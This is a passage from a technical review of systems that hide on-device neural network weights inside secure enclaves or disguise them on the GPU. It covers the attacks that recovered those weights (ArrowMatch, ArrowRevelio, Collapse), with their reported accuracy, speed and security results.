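| ResNet34 | 91.1 → 91.8% | 81.0 → 76.5% | 88.2 → 86.2% | 87.7 → 89.6% |
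| VGG16 | 91.6 → 93.1% | 73.0 → 73.1% | 89.7 → 89.4% | 89.2 → 89.5% |
| VGG19 | 92.5 → 92.7% | 71.4 → 73.2% | 89.6 → 90.7% | 90.0 → 89.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet because ResNet18 is a better network. In this average, gains on some models offset losses on others. The fairest comparison is with the ResNet18 victims, since both versions then use the same basic network. The accuracy loss there averaged 1.2 percentage points and was 3.2 points on CIFAR-100.

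The largest accuracy loss was 4.5 points, for ResNet34 on CIFAR-100. No sliced model exceeded 77% accuracy on that dataset, so the more accurate ResNets lost some accuracy, while a VGG victim with 71% to 73% lost none. Zhang and colleagues say a company can choose another common model as the backbone, and a stronger one might remove this limit.

### Speed and memory

The slices account for 4.95% of the model's computation on average in the 12 main cases and 1.17% in the eight others. The older designs needed between 82% and 95% of the computation to stop model stealing in the main cases.

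The share varies from 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets to 0.27% for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper networks need a smaller proportion of slices. A simpler explanation may be that the percentages appear to be shares of the original victim's computation, while the backbone is always a ResNet18. ResNet34 takes about twice as much computation as ResNet18, and its share on CIFAR-10 is about half as large (1.83% against 3.80%), as expected if both used slices of the same size.

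Li and colleagues measured speed on a desktop PC with an Intel SGX enclave and an Nvidia GTX 1080 GPU. The ranges below cover the four datasets, in images per second:

| | AlexNet | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | VGG16 | VGG19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model in the enclave | 6.6 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| TEESlice, backbone on the ordinary processor | 35–58 | 38–49 | 38–49 | 35–53 | 41–53 |
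| TEESlice, backbone on the GPU | 41–86 | 47–65 | 40–61 | 42–73 | 52–71 |
| No protection, ordinary processor | 61 | 80 | 46 | 11 | 9 |
| No protection, GPU | 495 | 289 | 102 | 103 | 84 |

All the sliced models processed more than the 30 images a second needed for real-time use. In the main cases, they ran on average 18 times as fast as the whole model in the enclave. VGG16 accounts for most of that average. It sped up by a factor of 27 to 47, compared with 6 to 13 for AlexNet and ResNet18.

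VGG16 gained so much partly because TEESlice replaced it with a smaller network. Even without slicing, a whole ResNet18 runs five times as fast in the enclave as a whole VGG16. Every sliced model with a GPU was between 5 and 11 times as fast as a ResNet18 in the enclave, which is a better estimate of what slicing itself achieves.

An unprotected ResNet18 on the GPU was four to six times as fast as the sliced version. Even on the ordinary processor, without a GPU, it was faster than the sliced model with one. The breakdown of running time shows why:

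| Step | Share of the time |
| --- | --- |
| Computing the slices in the enclave | 40.49% |
| Moving data between the enclave and the GPU | 35.61% |
| Computing the backbone's non-linear layers in the enclave | 20.96% |
| Computing the backbone's linear layers on the GPU | 2.84% |

Even an infinitely fast GPU would save less than 3% of the time. The slices do under 5% of the computation on average but take 40% of the time, because the enclave is slow. Using the GPU instead of the ordinary processor made the sliced models only about 28% faster on average. Most of the speedup therefore comes from moving work out of the enclave, whether to the GPU or the ordinary processor.

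The sliced models used between 32 and 64 MB of enclave memory, which fits within the roughly 93 MB that SGX provides but far exceeds the 7 MB or so that one common TrustZone system gives an application on a phone. Running TEESlice on such a phone would require a larger secure memory or loading the model in pieces, and the desktop speeds don't show how either change would affect performance. Those speeds also exclude the time needed to prepare masks.

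### BART and vision transformers

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a sliced version of the language model BART. The surrogates' accuracies were:

| | Film reviews | Paraphrases | Whether one sentence follows from another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model hidden | 50.92% | 68.87% | 48.38% |
| TEESlice | 50.92% | 68.64% | 46.93% |
| No protection | 92.55% | 85.05% | 66.79% |

The slices appear to match full shielding almost exactly, but the attacker did no better than guessing in either case (calling every film review positive would score exactly 50.92%). Because both attacks failed completely, the test can't show whether the slices would have helped a more capable attacker. It does rule out an easy theft like those from the older designs.

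The journal extension by Li and colleagues adds experiments on vision transformers, under the heading of large language models. Vision transformers classify images, but they share the attention mechanism of language models. The tests covered four versions, with 12 or 24 blocks of layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Training began with 24 or 48 LoRA slices, and the company's loop then removed the least important ones.

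The slices that remained took only 0.089% of the model's computation on average. The relative loss of accuracy averaged 0.235%, and no model lost more than 0.8 percentage points. (The caption of the results table says that the original model's figures come first, but the order is evidently the reverse, since the first figure for computation is always the tiny one.)

The results show that small private slices are accurate enough, but Li and colleagues ran no stealing attack on these models, so the results don't show that the slices are secure. The 0.089% counts only the slices and leaves out the non-linear layers and any ordinary attention that remains. Li and colleagues also did not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it switches to linear attention or how fast the resulting model runs, so the practical drawbacks of slicing a large language model remain unclear.

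### Evidence from other groups

Nearly all the measurements of TEESlice come from the group that designed it. Sun and colleagues compared their later system, TensorShield, with seven alternatives, including DarkneTZ, Serdab and ShadowNet, but not TEESlice. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* repeats the claim that TEESlice gives black-box-level protection without a new experiment. Huang and colleagues' survey lists representative model-stealing attacks on phones, none of which targets private slices.

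The AegisGuard results give some indirect support. If the public weights plus some private adapters gave the attacker no measurable advantage there, the public weights alone shouldn't either. But AegisGuard uses different models and a different kind of private module, so it isn't a replication of TEESlice.

Other designs also keep a private branch in the enclave, but not everything outside it is public. MirrorNet (2023) runs a deliberately inaccurate model on the GPU and corrects its output with a small companion network in the enclave. According to Li and colleagues, the GPU model still leaks some private information. TBNet divides a network into two branches and transfers knowledge to the one in the enclave.

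## Can the exposed weights be disguised instead?

A company can also put its private weights on the GPU in an altered form and have the enclave correct the results. The published disguises are fast, but most leave each weight vector similar enough to its public counterpart for an attacker to match the two. In 2025, one attack of this kind undid five disguises almost completely.

### Why designers turned to disguises

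Large language models made shielding private weights harder. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 66% of a language model's computation to the linear layers, 25% to attention and under 8% to everything else. The linear layers also hold nearly all the weights, so exposing them unaltered lets an attacker copy the model, but running them in the enclave is too slow.

In *TransLinkGuard*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) attribute the older designs' weakness to having the enclave compute with every weight it protects. Enclaves are slow, so they can protect only a few weights this way. If the weights are disguised and the enclave only has to undo the disguise, it can protect all of them.

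Disguising the weights also works on a finished model, while private slices need extra training. Li, Xie and colleagues add that slices protect only what the company learned from its private data and leave other valuable weights exposed. This matters only if those weights aren't already public.

### Why the correction has to be cheap

Let X be a layer's input, with one row of n numbers for each of t tokens, and let W be the layer's n × n weight matrix. The GPU holds a disguised matrix W̃ and computes XW̃, which the enclave has to turn into XW.

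Computing XW directly takes n²t multiplications. The correction must take far fewer, or the enclave would save little by not running the layer itself. Most designs aim for roughly nt. For BERT-Base, a small language model with n = 768, and a text of t = 128 tokens, that is about 98,000 multiplications instead of 75 million.

A fully random mask fails this test. Suppose the company adds a table R of independent random numbers to W. The GPU then returns

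X(W + R) = XW + XR

and the enclave has to subtract XR. But R is as large as W and has no structure to exploit, so computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, therefore call such a mask self-defeating.

The enclave can't prepare the correction in advance either, because the correction depends on X, which the enclave doesn't know until the user supplies it. TEESlice can do so because it masks the data, so its correction depends only on the mask and the fixed weights. Memory is another obstacle. According to *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025), full masks for a model with seven billion weights would take several gigabytes, while enclaves on such devices typically have at most 128 MB.

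Practical disguises therefore use changes with a simple structure. Zhou, Li and colleagues identify four kinds:

| Change | Designs | What the GPU holds | How the enclave corrects the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering | TransLinkGuard | WΠ, where Π shuffles the columns | Restores the order |
| Rescaling | SOTER, TSQP | μW in SOTER, W/s in TSQP | Divides by μ or multiplies by s |
| Sparse changes | NNSplitter, Magnitude | W + S, where S is nearly all zeros | Subtracts XS |
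| Low-rank mask | LoRO | W + ABᵀ, where A and B are thin tables | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ |

### Reordering and rescaling

TransLinkGuard gives each block of a language model its own secret order, π. In the attention part of the block, three sets of weights (query, key and value) process the input and a fourth produces the output. The company reorders the rows of the first three and the columns of the fourth:

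W_q′ = πᵀW_q, W_k′ = πᵀW_k, W_v′ = πᵀW_v, W_o′ = W_oπ

If the input is shuffled to match, as xπ, the two shuffles cancel and xππᵀW_q = xW_q. If the input is in the ordinary order, its entries are multiplied by the wrong weights. Between blocks, the enclave rearranges the data from one secret order to the next and hides the rearrangement with one-time masks.

Li, Xie and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing one block's order is 1/d!, where d is the number of positions (4,096 in LLaMA). They attacked five language models across 20 combinations of model and task. The surrogates' accuracy averaged 1.01 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.81 times against Serdab and 2.50 times with no protection. For LLaMA2-7B on school mathematics problems, the surrogate scored 0.47% and the original 42.68%. The enclave did less than 0.1% of the computation, but Li, Xie and colleagues did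 not measure running times.

They also tested the defense against an attacker who knew the design. He froze the other exposed weights and retrained the layers around the enclave's rearrangement, hoping the network would work without it. He had to relearn about a third of the network, and he did only slightly better than the black-box attacker.

Neither attacker tried to recover the order by comparing the weights with the public model. In the same experiments, however, the attack on ShadowNet started with filters already restored to their original order using such a comparison. TransLinkGuard therefore faced a weaker attack than ShadowNet, one of the designs it appeared to beat.

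SOTER's secret multiplier is the simplest form of rescaling, and Shen and colleagues reported that it protects models about as well as full shielding. TSQP applies rescaling to networks that store each weight as a small whole number times a scale shared by many weights. For example, a weight of 0.3 is stored as 60 × 0.005. The GPU gets the 60, and the enclave keeps the 0.005 and multiplies the output by it. TSQP also trains the model to be less similar to the public model it was derived from.

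According to Wang, Dong and colleagues, the TSQP and TransLinkGuard papers measured the strength of their disguises against an attacker who starts training from the disguised weights without changing them first. This is a weak test, because an attacker might be able to remove the disguise before training.

### Sparse changes and low-rank masks

Damaging a network can take very few changes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, look for a table of changes ΔW that minimises

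−L(W + ΔW) + λ‖ΔW‖₀

where L is the model's loss, ‖ΔW‖₀ is the number of weights changed and λ sets how strongly to discourage extra changes. Only weights close to a chosen value c are eligible. The enclave can then store c once as the original value of all of them, along with their positions. The changed weights also stay within the model's normal range so that they don't stand out.

Changing 275 of the more than 11 million weights in ResNet18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the same as guessing. Zhou, Luo and colleagues report that the damage also resisted fine-tuning and norm clipping, which limits the size of weights.

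The drop to 10% shows that the damaged model is useless as it stands, but it may be easy to repair, because more than 99.99% of the weights are exactly right. An attacker with the public model can look for weights that differ from their public values by much more than fine-tuning would explain, and relearn only those. Magnitude also fits this category, since removing a weight of 0.84 is the same as adding −0.84 to it, but it hides far more of the weights, about 1%.

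LoRO changes every weight without a full random table. It multiplies two thin tables, A and B, to make a mask the same size as the weight table W, then adds the mask to W. Suppose W has the rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.1), with A = (4, −3) and B = (1, 2). The mask ABᵀ has the rows (4, 8) and (−3, −6), so the GPU holds the rows (4.1, 8.2) and (−2.7, −6.1).

For an input of (1, 1), the GPU returns (1.4, 2.1). The enclave multiplies the input by A to get 4 − 3 = 1, then multiplies that by B to get (1, 2). It subtracts this from the GPU's result to get the correct output, (0.4, 0.1). The saving is larger in a real model, where the two tables are tiny compared with a full layer, like LoRA's pair of thin layers. LoRO saves more memory by reusing a few of these tables to make the masks for all the layers.

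Xiong and colleagues developed LoRO after building their own attack on earlier disguises. The attack uses the public model to undo shuffles, estimates secret multipliers by comparing the variance of the disguised and public weights, and finds sparse changes by looking for anomalies. It reached at least 3.37 times the black-box accuracy against earlier disguises but only 0.94 times against LoRO. They report that LoRO multiplies delay by 1.49, compared with 112 for running the model in the enclave.

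### Mixing the weights together

GroupCover, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed for image networks, sorts a layer's filters into k groups, replaces the filters in each group with random combinations of them, and shuffles the result. If a group contained just two filters, f and g, the GPU might hold 2f + 3g and f − 4g. Neither has to resemble f or g, but the enclave knows the combinations and can solve for the correct outputs.

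Zhang, Wang and colleagues report security comparable to full shielding and more than three times better than earlier designs, with 19% overhead compared with an unprotected model. But the correction requires a lot of computation. Wang, Dong and colleagues calculate that it takes n²t/k multiplications, and they regard k as a small constant. With 768 columns in eight groups, the enclave would do an eighth as many multiplications as the layer itself. GroupCover was also slow in tests by Sun, Jiang and colleagues.

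*Amulet* (2025) also mixes the weights thoroughly but avoids undoing the mixture after every layer. It replaces the weights of layer i with

Q_{i−1}⁻¹ W_i Q_i

where each Q is a random invertible table. The data leave one layer multiplied by Q_{i−1}, and the next layer's Q_{i−1}⁻¹ cancels it. Special masks carry the data through the non-linear steps, so the enclave only has to disguise the original input and recover the final output. The heavy multiplications happen before the user's input arrives, but the enclave has to prepare fresh masks for each input, a burden *Amulet* shares with TEESlice.

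### Matching weights by direction

Wang, Dong and colleagues found that reordering and rescaling share a weakness, which is that neither changes the direction of the columns of W. Each column is a vector whose direction depends only on the proportions between its numbers. Doubling every number makes the vector longer without turning it, and moving the column elsewhere in the table doesn't turn it either.

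Fine-tuning hardly changes the direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured this using cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Across three models and four datasets, the average distance between a private vector and the public vector it came from was 0.0006. The next-closest public vector was at 0.80, and a random one at 0.995.

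Suppose a public column is (3, 4). Fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 3.9), and the company multiplies it by 10 and moves it. The attacker sees (31, 39) and computes

(3 × 31 + 4 × 39) / (5 × 49.82) = 249 / 249.1 ≈ 0.9996

If another public column is (4, −3), its similarity to (31, 39) is only 0.03, so the attacker knows which position the disguised column belongs in. He then estimates the multiplier by comparing the length of the matching public column, 5, with that of the disguised one, 49.82. Scaling (31, 39) by 5/49.82 gives about (3.11, 3.91), very close to the private weights.

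The attack, ArrowMatch, does this for the whole model:

1. It compares every disguised vector with every public vector in the same layer and assigns it to the position of the most similar one.
2. It scales each vector to the length of its public counterpart, then trains the model on a small labelled dataset to correct the lengths.

When a design reorders rows instead of columns, as TransLinkGuard does in part of each block, the attacker can compare rows in the same way.

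### How well ArrowMatch worked

Wang, Dong and colleagues attacked SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo, which was originally designed to train models confidentially in the cloud. They tested the attacks on BERT-Base, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and two sizes of the language model GPT-2, the larger of which has 1.5 billion weights. The tasks came from three image and four text datasets, and the attacker had labelled data amounting to less than 1% of each training set.

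These are five of the 12 combinations of model and task, with the surrogates' accuracies in per cent:

| | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base, Food101 | BERT-Base, film reviews | GPT2-Base, sentence inference | GPT2-XL, film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box baseline | 92.76 | 91.49 | 91.86 | 81.15 | 94.95 |
| SOTER | 87.77 | 83.38 | 90.37 | 79.93 | 94.72 |
| TSQP | 86.77 | 81.83 | 91.06 | 73.29 | 95.18 |
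| TransLinkGuard | 89.89 | 85.56 | 91.74 | 81.15 | 94.95 |
| Tempo | 89.86 | 84.78 | 91.28 | 81.07 | 94.95 |
| ShadowNet | 89.50 | 84.61 | 91.40 | 81.08 | 94.95 |
| Black-box baseline | 44.08 | 36.25 | 55.28 | 42.64 | 66.97 |

On average, the attacks reached 1.67 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. The average share of the gap they recovered ranged from 92% for TSQP to 98% for TransLinkGuard, as calculated from the published accuracies. None of the 60 attacks recovered less than 75%.

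Some of the black-box baselines look too low here as well. GPT2-Base scored 48.85% on film reviews, which have only two possible labels. The relative accuracies may therefore be inflated, but the surrogates came so close to the original models that the disguises would look ineffective even with a better baseline.

Training from the disguised weights without undoing the disguise gave only 0.64 times the black-box accuracy, and the result was usually close to guessing. A designer who tested only that attack would have thought the disguise worked perfectly. ArrowMatch, which undoes the disguise, put at least 99.98% of the vectors in the right positions in each of the 11 combinations that used ViT-Base, BERT-Base or GPT2-Base.

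TSQP's special training made only a small difference. Pushing the weights further from the public model would hide them better, but it would also lose the general abilities that made the public model worth starting from. SOTER kept 20% of the weights in the enclave, and the attack still closed about 95% of the gap.

The attack worked equally well on models fine-tuned with LoRA, reaching 1.66 to 1.70 times the black-box accuracy. Wang, Dong and colleagues left out GroupCover because of its high overhead, so these results don't show whether mixing would have resisted the attack.

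### ArrowCloak turns the vectors

To hide the directions, Wang, Dong and colleagues designed ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. The company first makes the secret vector v from a random combination of the layer's columns:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k_n w_n

It then replaces each column w_i with

w̃_i = p_i w_i + q_i v

where p_i and q_i are secret numbers, and shuffles the columns.

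With v = (2, −1), p = 1 and q = 5, the earlier private column (3.1, 3.9) becomes (13.1, −1.1) on the GPU. Its similarity to the public column (3, 4) is only 0.53. For an input of (1, 1), the GPU returns 12. The enclave multiplies the input by v to get 1, then subtracts five times that from 12 to get the correct answer, 7.

The correction takes little computation because all the columns share v. The enclave multiplies the input by v once, which takes nt multiplications, and then scales the result for each column. In the notation of the earlier table, ArrowCloak combines a rank-one mask with rescaling and reordering.

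The same method helps with attention, which TEESlice's one-time masks can't protect without a lot of computation. ArrowCloak disguises both of the quantities that attention multiplies, using one secret vector for each. The enclave can then handle the unwanted terms in the product, because they involve multiplying a table by a single vector instead of by another table.

### The reported protection and cost

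ArrowMatch averaged 60.00% accuracy against ArrowCloak, or 1.10 times the black-box baseline. The lowest accuracies it had reached against the earlier disguises averaged 87.18%, or 1.65 times the baseline. Wang, Dong and colleagues call this a 6.5-fold improvement, because the attacker's advantage over the baseline fell from 65% to 10%. ArrowCloak also made the directions of the weight vectors almost unrecognisable, with an average cosine distance of about 0.90 from the original public vectors.

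On average, the attacker recovered 9% of the gap, but results varied widely. The share was 35% for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 and 50% for BERT-Base on film reviews, while in three other cases the attacker did worse than the baseline. Differences of this size probably come partly from the training.

The attacker's average advantage over a black-box attacker with the same labels stayed at 10% even when both had labels for up to half of the training set. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the advantage was 1%. All these tests used ArrowMatch, the attack that ArrowCloak was designed to stop.

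They measured speed on a desktop PC with an Intel SGX enclave and a GTX 1080 GPU. The times are in milliseconds per input:

| | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model in the enclave | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom, which does not disguise the weights | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

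ArrowCloak was on average 2.83 times as fast as the enclave alone, and its advantage grew with model size. It took 42% to 50% longer than Slalom, mostly because of the correction, which took up 41% of its running time, compared with 16% for the GPU's computation. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected model on the GPU, so it doesn't show how much speed the company gives up overall.

### The claimed link to a hard problem

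Wang, Dong and colleagues also argue that undoing ArrowCloak would mean solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers use to build encryption. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of whole numbers s and publishes many pairs (a, b), where

b = a · s + e (mod u)

Each a is a random list, e is a small random error and u is a fixed modulus. The task is to find s.

If s is (2, 5), a is (3, 4) and u is 17, then a · s is 26, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. Adding an error of 1 makes the published b 10. Anyone could find s by solving ordinary linear equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers know of no efficient method when the errors are suitable and the list is long enough.

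To connect this to ArrowCloak, Wang, Dong and colleagues write the whole disguise as multiplication by a secret table H̃, so that W_obf = W_vic H̃. Here W_obf is the disguised table and W_vic the private one. With W_pre for the public table, it follows that

W_pre = W_obf H̃⁻¹ + (W_pre − W_vic)

The attacker knows W_pre and W_obf, which correspond to b and a. The secret is H̃⁻¹, and the changes from fine-tuning act as the errors.

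LWE needs errors that follow a suitable distribution and aren't too small. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that the fine-tuning changes were close to normally distributed and that, after conversion to whole numbers, their standard deviation exceeded the required 2√n, or about 55 for n = 768. From this, they concluded that recovering the private weights is computationally hard. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) rejected this argument in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. They broke ArrowCloak in practice, as did Zhou, Li and colleagues.

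## Did the stronger disguises hold in 2026?

ArrowCloak and LoRO withstood the attacks of 2025, but new attacks broke both in 2026. In August, an attack called ArrowRevelio rebuilt models disguised by ArrowCloak without querying them. In September, another attack, Collapse, defeated ArrowCloak, LoRO and three older designs. Four newer designs remain unbroken, but they have been tested against few serious attacks.

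### Why Learning with Errors does not protect ArrowCloak

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found three faults in the argument for ArrowCloak's security. Its designers had argued that undoing the disguise is as hard as solving the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors.

ArrowCloak's designers showed that it can be written as an LWE problem, but this doesn't prove that breaking it is as hard as solving LWE. Some problems of that form are easy, such as those in which every error is zero. To prove that ArrowCloak is as hard to break, the designers would have to show that anyone who could break it could also solve LWE.

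The conversion to whole numbers also goes wrong. LWE uses whole numbers, so the designers multiplied each table by a large constant and rounded the results. But the equation multiplies two of the tables together, which scales their product by the square of the constant, while the other terms are scaled only by the constant. With 6 = 2 × 3 and a constant of 10, the left side becomes 60 and the right side 600. Taking remainders afterwards doesn't fix this.

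Cryptographers believe LWE is hard when the equations are uniformly random and the errors are independent of them. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights. The errors often didn't have the required bell-shaped distribution either. Only one of 48 protected layers in a vision transformer passed the designers' test for it. All 73 in BERT-Base passed, but the attack still put every BERT column back in its place.

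Chiang, Zingg and colleagues independently found a flaw in the LWE argument while developing their own design, MOSAIC. Neither criticism proves that ArrowCloak is easy to break, so Liu and colleagues went on to attack it.

### Removing the shared direction

ArrowCloak masks every column of a layer with a multiple of the same secret vector v, so an attacker who finds the direction of v can remove it from every column at once. This weakness resembles the reuse of stored noise vectors that Saini and colleagues exploited.

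Suppose the private columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and v is their sum, (1, 1, 1). The company doubles the first column and adds 7v, triples the second and subtracts 5v, and adds 4v to the third. The GPU then holds (9, 7, 7), (−5, −2, −5) and (4, 4, 5), which all lie close to the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1).

To remove the direction (1, 1, 1), the attacker subtracts from each column the average of its three numbers:

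| Exposed column | Average | After removal | Which equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 7, 7) | 7.67 | (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) | 2 × (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) |
| (−5, −2, −5) | −4 | (−1, 2, −1) | 3 × (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33) |
| (4, 4, 5) | 4.33 | (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) | 1 × (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) |

Subtracting the average from (1, 0, 0) gives (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), and the other two private columns give the other two vectors on the right. Removing the component along v from both the exposed columns and their originals therefore makes each pair point the same way again. The attacker doesn't have the private columns, but he has the public ones, whose directions fine-tuning barely changed. He can remove the component along v from those instead and match by direction, as ArrowMatch did.

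On a real layer, ArrowRevelio works as follows:

1. The attacker subtracts the average column from all the exposed columns and computes a singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which they vary most. The mask is so large that this is almost exactly the direction of v.
2. He removes that direction from both the exposed and the public columns.
3. He measures the cosine similarity of every exposed column to every public one and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
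4. For each pair, he finds the multiple of the public column and the multiple of the mask direction that together come closest to the exposed column. He subtracts the mask part and divides by the scale.

In step 4 of the example, the attacker finds that (9, 7, 7) is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 7 × (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the mask leaves (2, 0, 0), and halving that gives (1, 0, 0). The attacker uses the public column only to estimate the two multiples. He keeps the corrected exposed column, so he also gets the private changes from fine-tuning, except for the part along v.

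Three columns are too few for step 1 to work well, and the estimate in the example would be about 10 degrees off. In the real layers of three models, the error never exceeded 0.032 degrees. Liu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, the mask stands out more clearly as layers get wider, so larger models should be easier to attack.

### What ArrowRevelio recovered

Liu and colleagues attacked six combinations of model and task, without queries or training data. These are the four with a score for the task:

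| | Columns matched | Original model's score | Rebuilt model's score | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The scores are accuracies except in the last row, where they measure how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one. The whole attack on BERT took less than 12 seconds.

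The other two models were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned to draw jewellery and emoji. The attack matched every column in both. Given the same prompts, the rebuilt emoji model drew the same subjects as the original, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed. Liu and colleagues don't compare these images with the public generator's, so it is hard to tell how much of the resemblance came from the private weights.

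Liu and colleagues don't explain where the query-free attacker would get the starting values to match against BERT's final layer. This layer, one of the 73 protected, sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a general public language model has no such layer. An attacker who had to learn it from scratch would need some labelled examples, though probably not many, because it is small.

The attacker also needs the right public model, and the attack can help identify it by showing how well the columns match. With the public GPT-2 that the victim came from, each exposed column had one clearly best match. When the attack used a separately trained GPT-2 of the same shape, the best match was barely better than the second best, and only 0.09% of the columns ended up in the right place.

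### Would more secret directions help?

A company could add several secret vectors instead of one. The number of independent directions is the rank of the mask, r. Liu and colleagues tested higher ranks on BERT-Base, where each column of the mask has 768 numbers:

| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Agreement with the victim | Correction work, as a share of running the protected layers in the enclave |
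| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the rank in advance. The singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each direction, drop sharply after the last mask direction. This drop revealed the correct rank in all 72 layers at every setting tested. Matching still works at rank 512 because the remaining 256 dimensions are enough to tell the columns apart.

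Agreement falls because the attacker can't separate the mask from private changes that lie in the same directions, and the fitting step in effect fills those directions with public values. At rank 512, the attacker loses the private changes in two-thirds of the dimensions, and the rebuilt model does no better than guessing between two labels.

This is a weak defence because, at rank 512, the correction takes as much arithmetic as running the protected layers in the enclave, so the company gains nothing by using the GPU. The agreement figures also come from an attacker who makes no queries. With a few hundred labels he could train the rebuilt model further, which Liu and colleagues didn't try.

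### One formula for seven disguises

Collapse, the attack by Zhou, Li and colleagues, covers more designs. They showed that seven published disguises (ArrowCloak, LoRO, NNSplitter, Magnitude, SOTER, TSQP and TransLinkGuard) are special cases of

(W + S + L)DΠ

Here W is the matrix of private weights, S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D contains the secret column multipliers, and Π is the shuffle.

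The exposed column (9, 7, 7) from the earlier example fits the formula as 2 × (w + 3.5v), where w is the private column (1, 0, 0). Its entry in D is 2, its column of L is 3.5v, and S is zero.

ArrowCloak is the only one of the seven that combines several of these changes. Any combination of them, however long, reduces to the same formula. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and two rescalings to one rescaling. A sparse mask stays sparse after rescaling or shuffling, and the sum of two low-rank masks still has a low rank. One attack on the general formula therefore applies to every combination that takes little compute.

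None of the four changes completely hides a column's direction. Shuffling and rescaling do not mix columns. A sparse mask changes too few numbers to turn a column far. A low-rank mask can turn a column far, but changes it only within a few dimensions.

### Why changing the keys helps the attacker

SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak replace their secrets from time to time so an attacker can't build up observations of the same disguise. But the private weights stay the same, and each change gives the attacker another view of them.

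Suppose a private column is (1, 2). The first mask affects only the first number, so the attacker sees (6, 2). After the keys change, the mask affects only the second number, and the attacker sees (1, 9). If he knows which number each mask affects, he can take the 2 from the first version and the 1 from the second to recover the whole column, which neither version reveals alone.

Real masks point in arbitrary directions, and the columns come in a different order each time. Collapse deals with these problems in three stages.

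To line up two versions, the attacker takes 32 columns from each and counts how many independent directions the two sets contain together. If each mask has rank 2 and both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the count is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. Each private column that the two sets don't share adds one to the count, up to a maximum of 64. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then pairs them up by removing one from each set and checking whether the rest still match. The attacker pairs the other columns in the same way.

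To remove the low-rank masks, the attacker compares two separate blocks of columns from the same pair of versions. The blocks have only the mask directions in common, so he can find the masks by finding the directions they share. With four versions, he has two such pairs and can solve a set of linear equations to subtract the mask from every column.

The attacker matches the cleaned columns to the public model's columns by direction, estimates their scales, and looks for individual weights that differ suspiciously from their public values. He replaces those weights with the public values, then trains the model on a labelled dataset at most 1% the size of the original training set.

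Changing the keys also undermines the higher-rank masks in the previous table. ArrowRevelio uses only one version, so it loses the private changes in the mask's directions, but Collapse can recover them from the other versions. Under Zhou and colleagues' conditions, four versions should contain enough information for any rank up to about 128 in a layer whose columns have 768 numbers, though their worked example uses rank 2.

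Zhou and colleagues kept the sparse mask fixed in their experiments. For a mask that also changes, they propose repeating the count on random subsets of rows, because subsets that avoid the altered weights give the normal result. They report no test of this version of the attack.

### How well Collapse worked

The attack covered five of the seven designs, plus a disguise that combines all four changes. Zhou and colleagues did not run it on SOTER or Magnitude. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three language tasks, except for ViT-Base, which they tested only on CIFAR-100:

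| | ViT-Base | BERT-Base | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box baseline | 90.4 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 93.9 |
| NNSplitter | 90.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| LoRO | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| TSQP | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.3 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| ArrowCloak | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| All four changes combined | 90.6 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 92.1 |
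| Black-box baseline | 68.4 | 55.8 | 59.9 | 69.8 |

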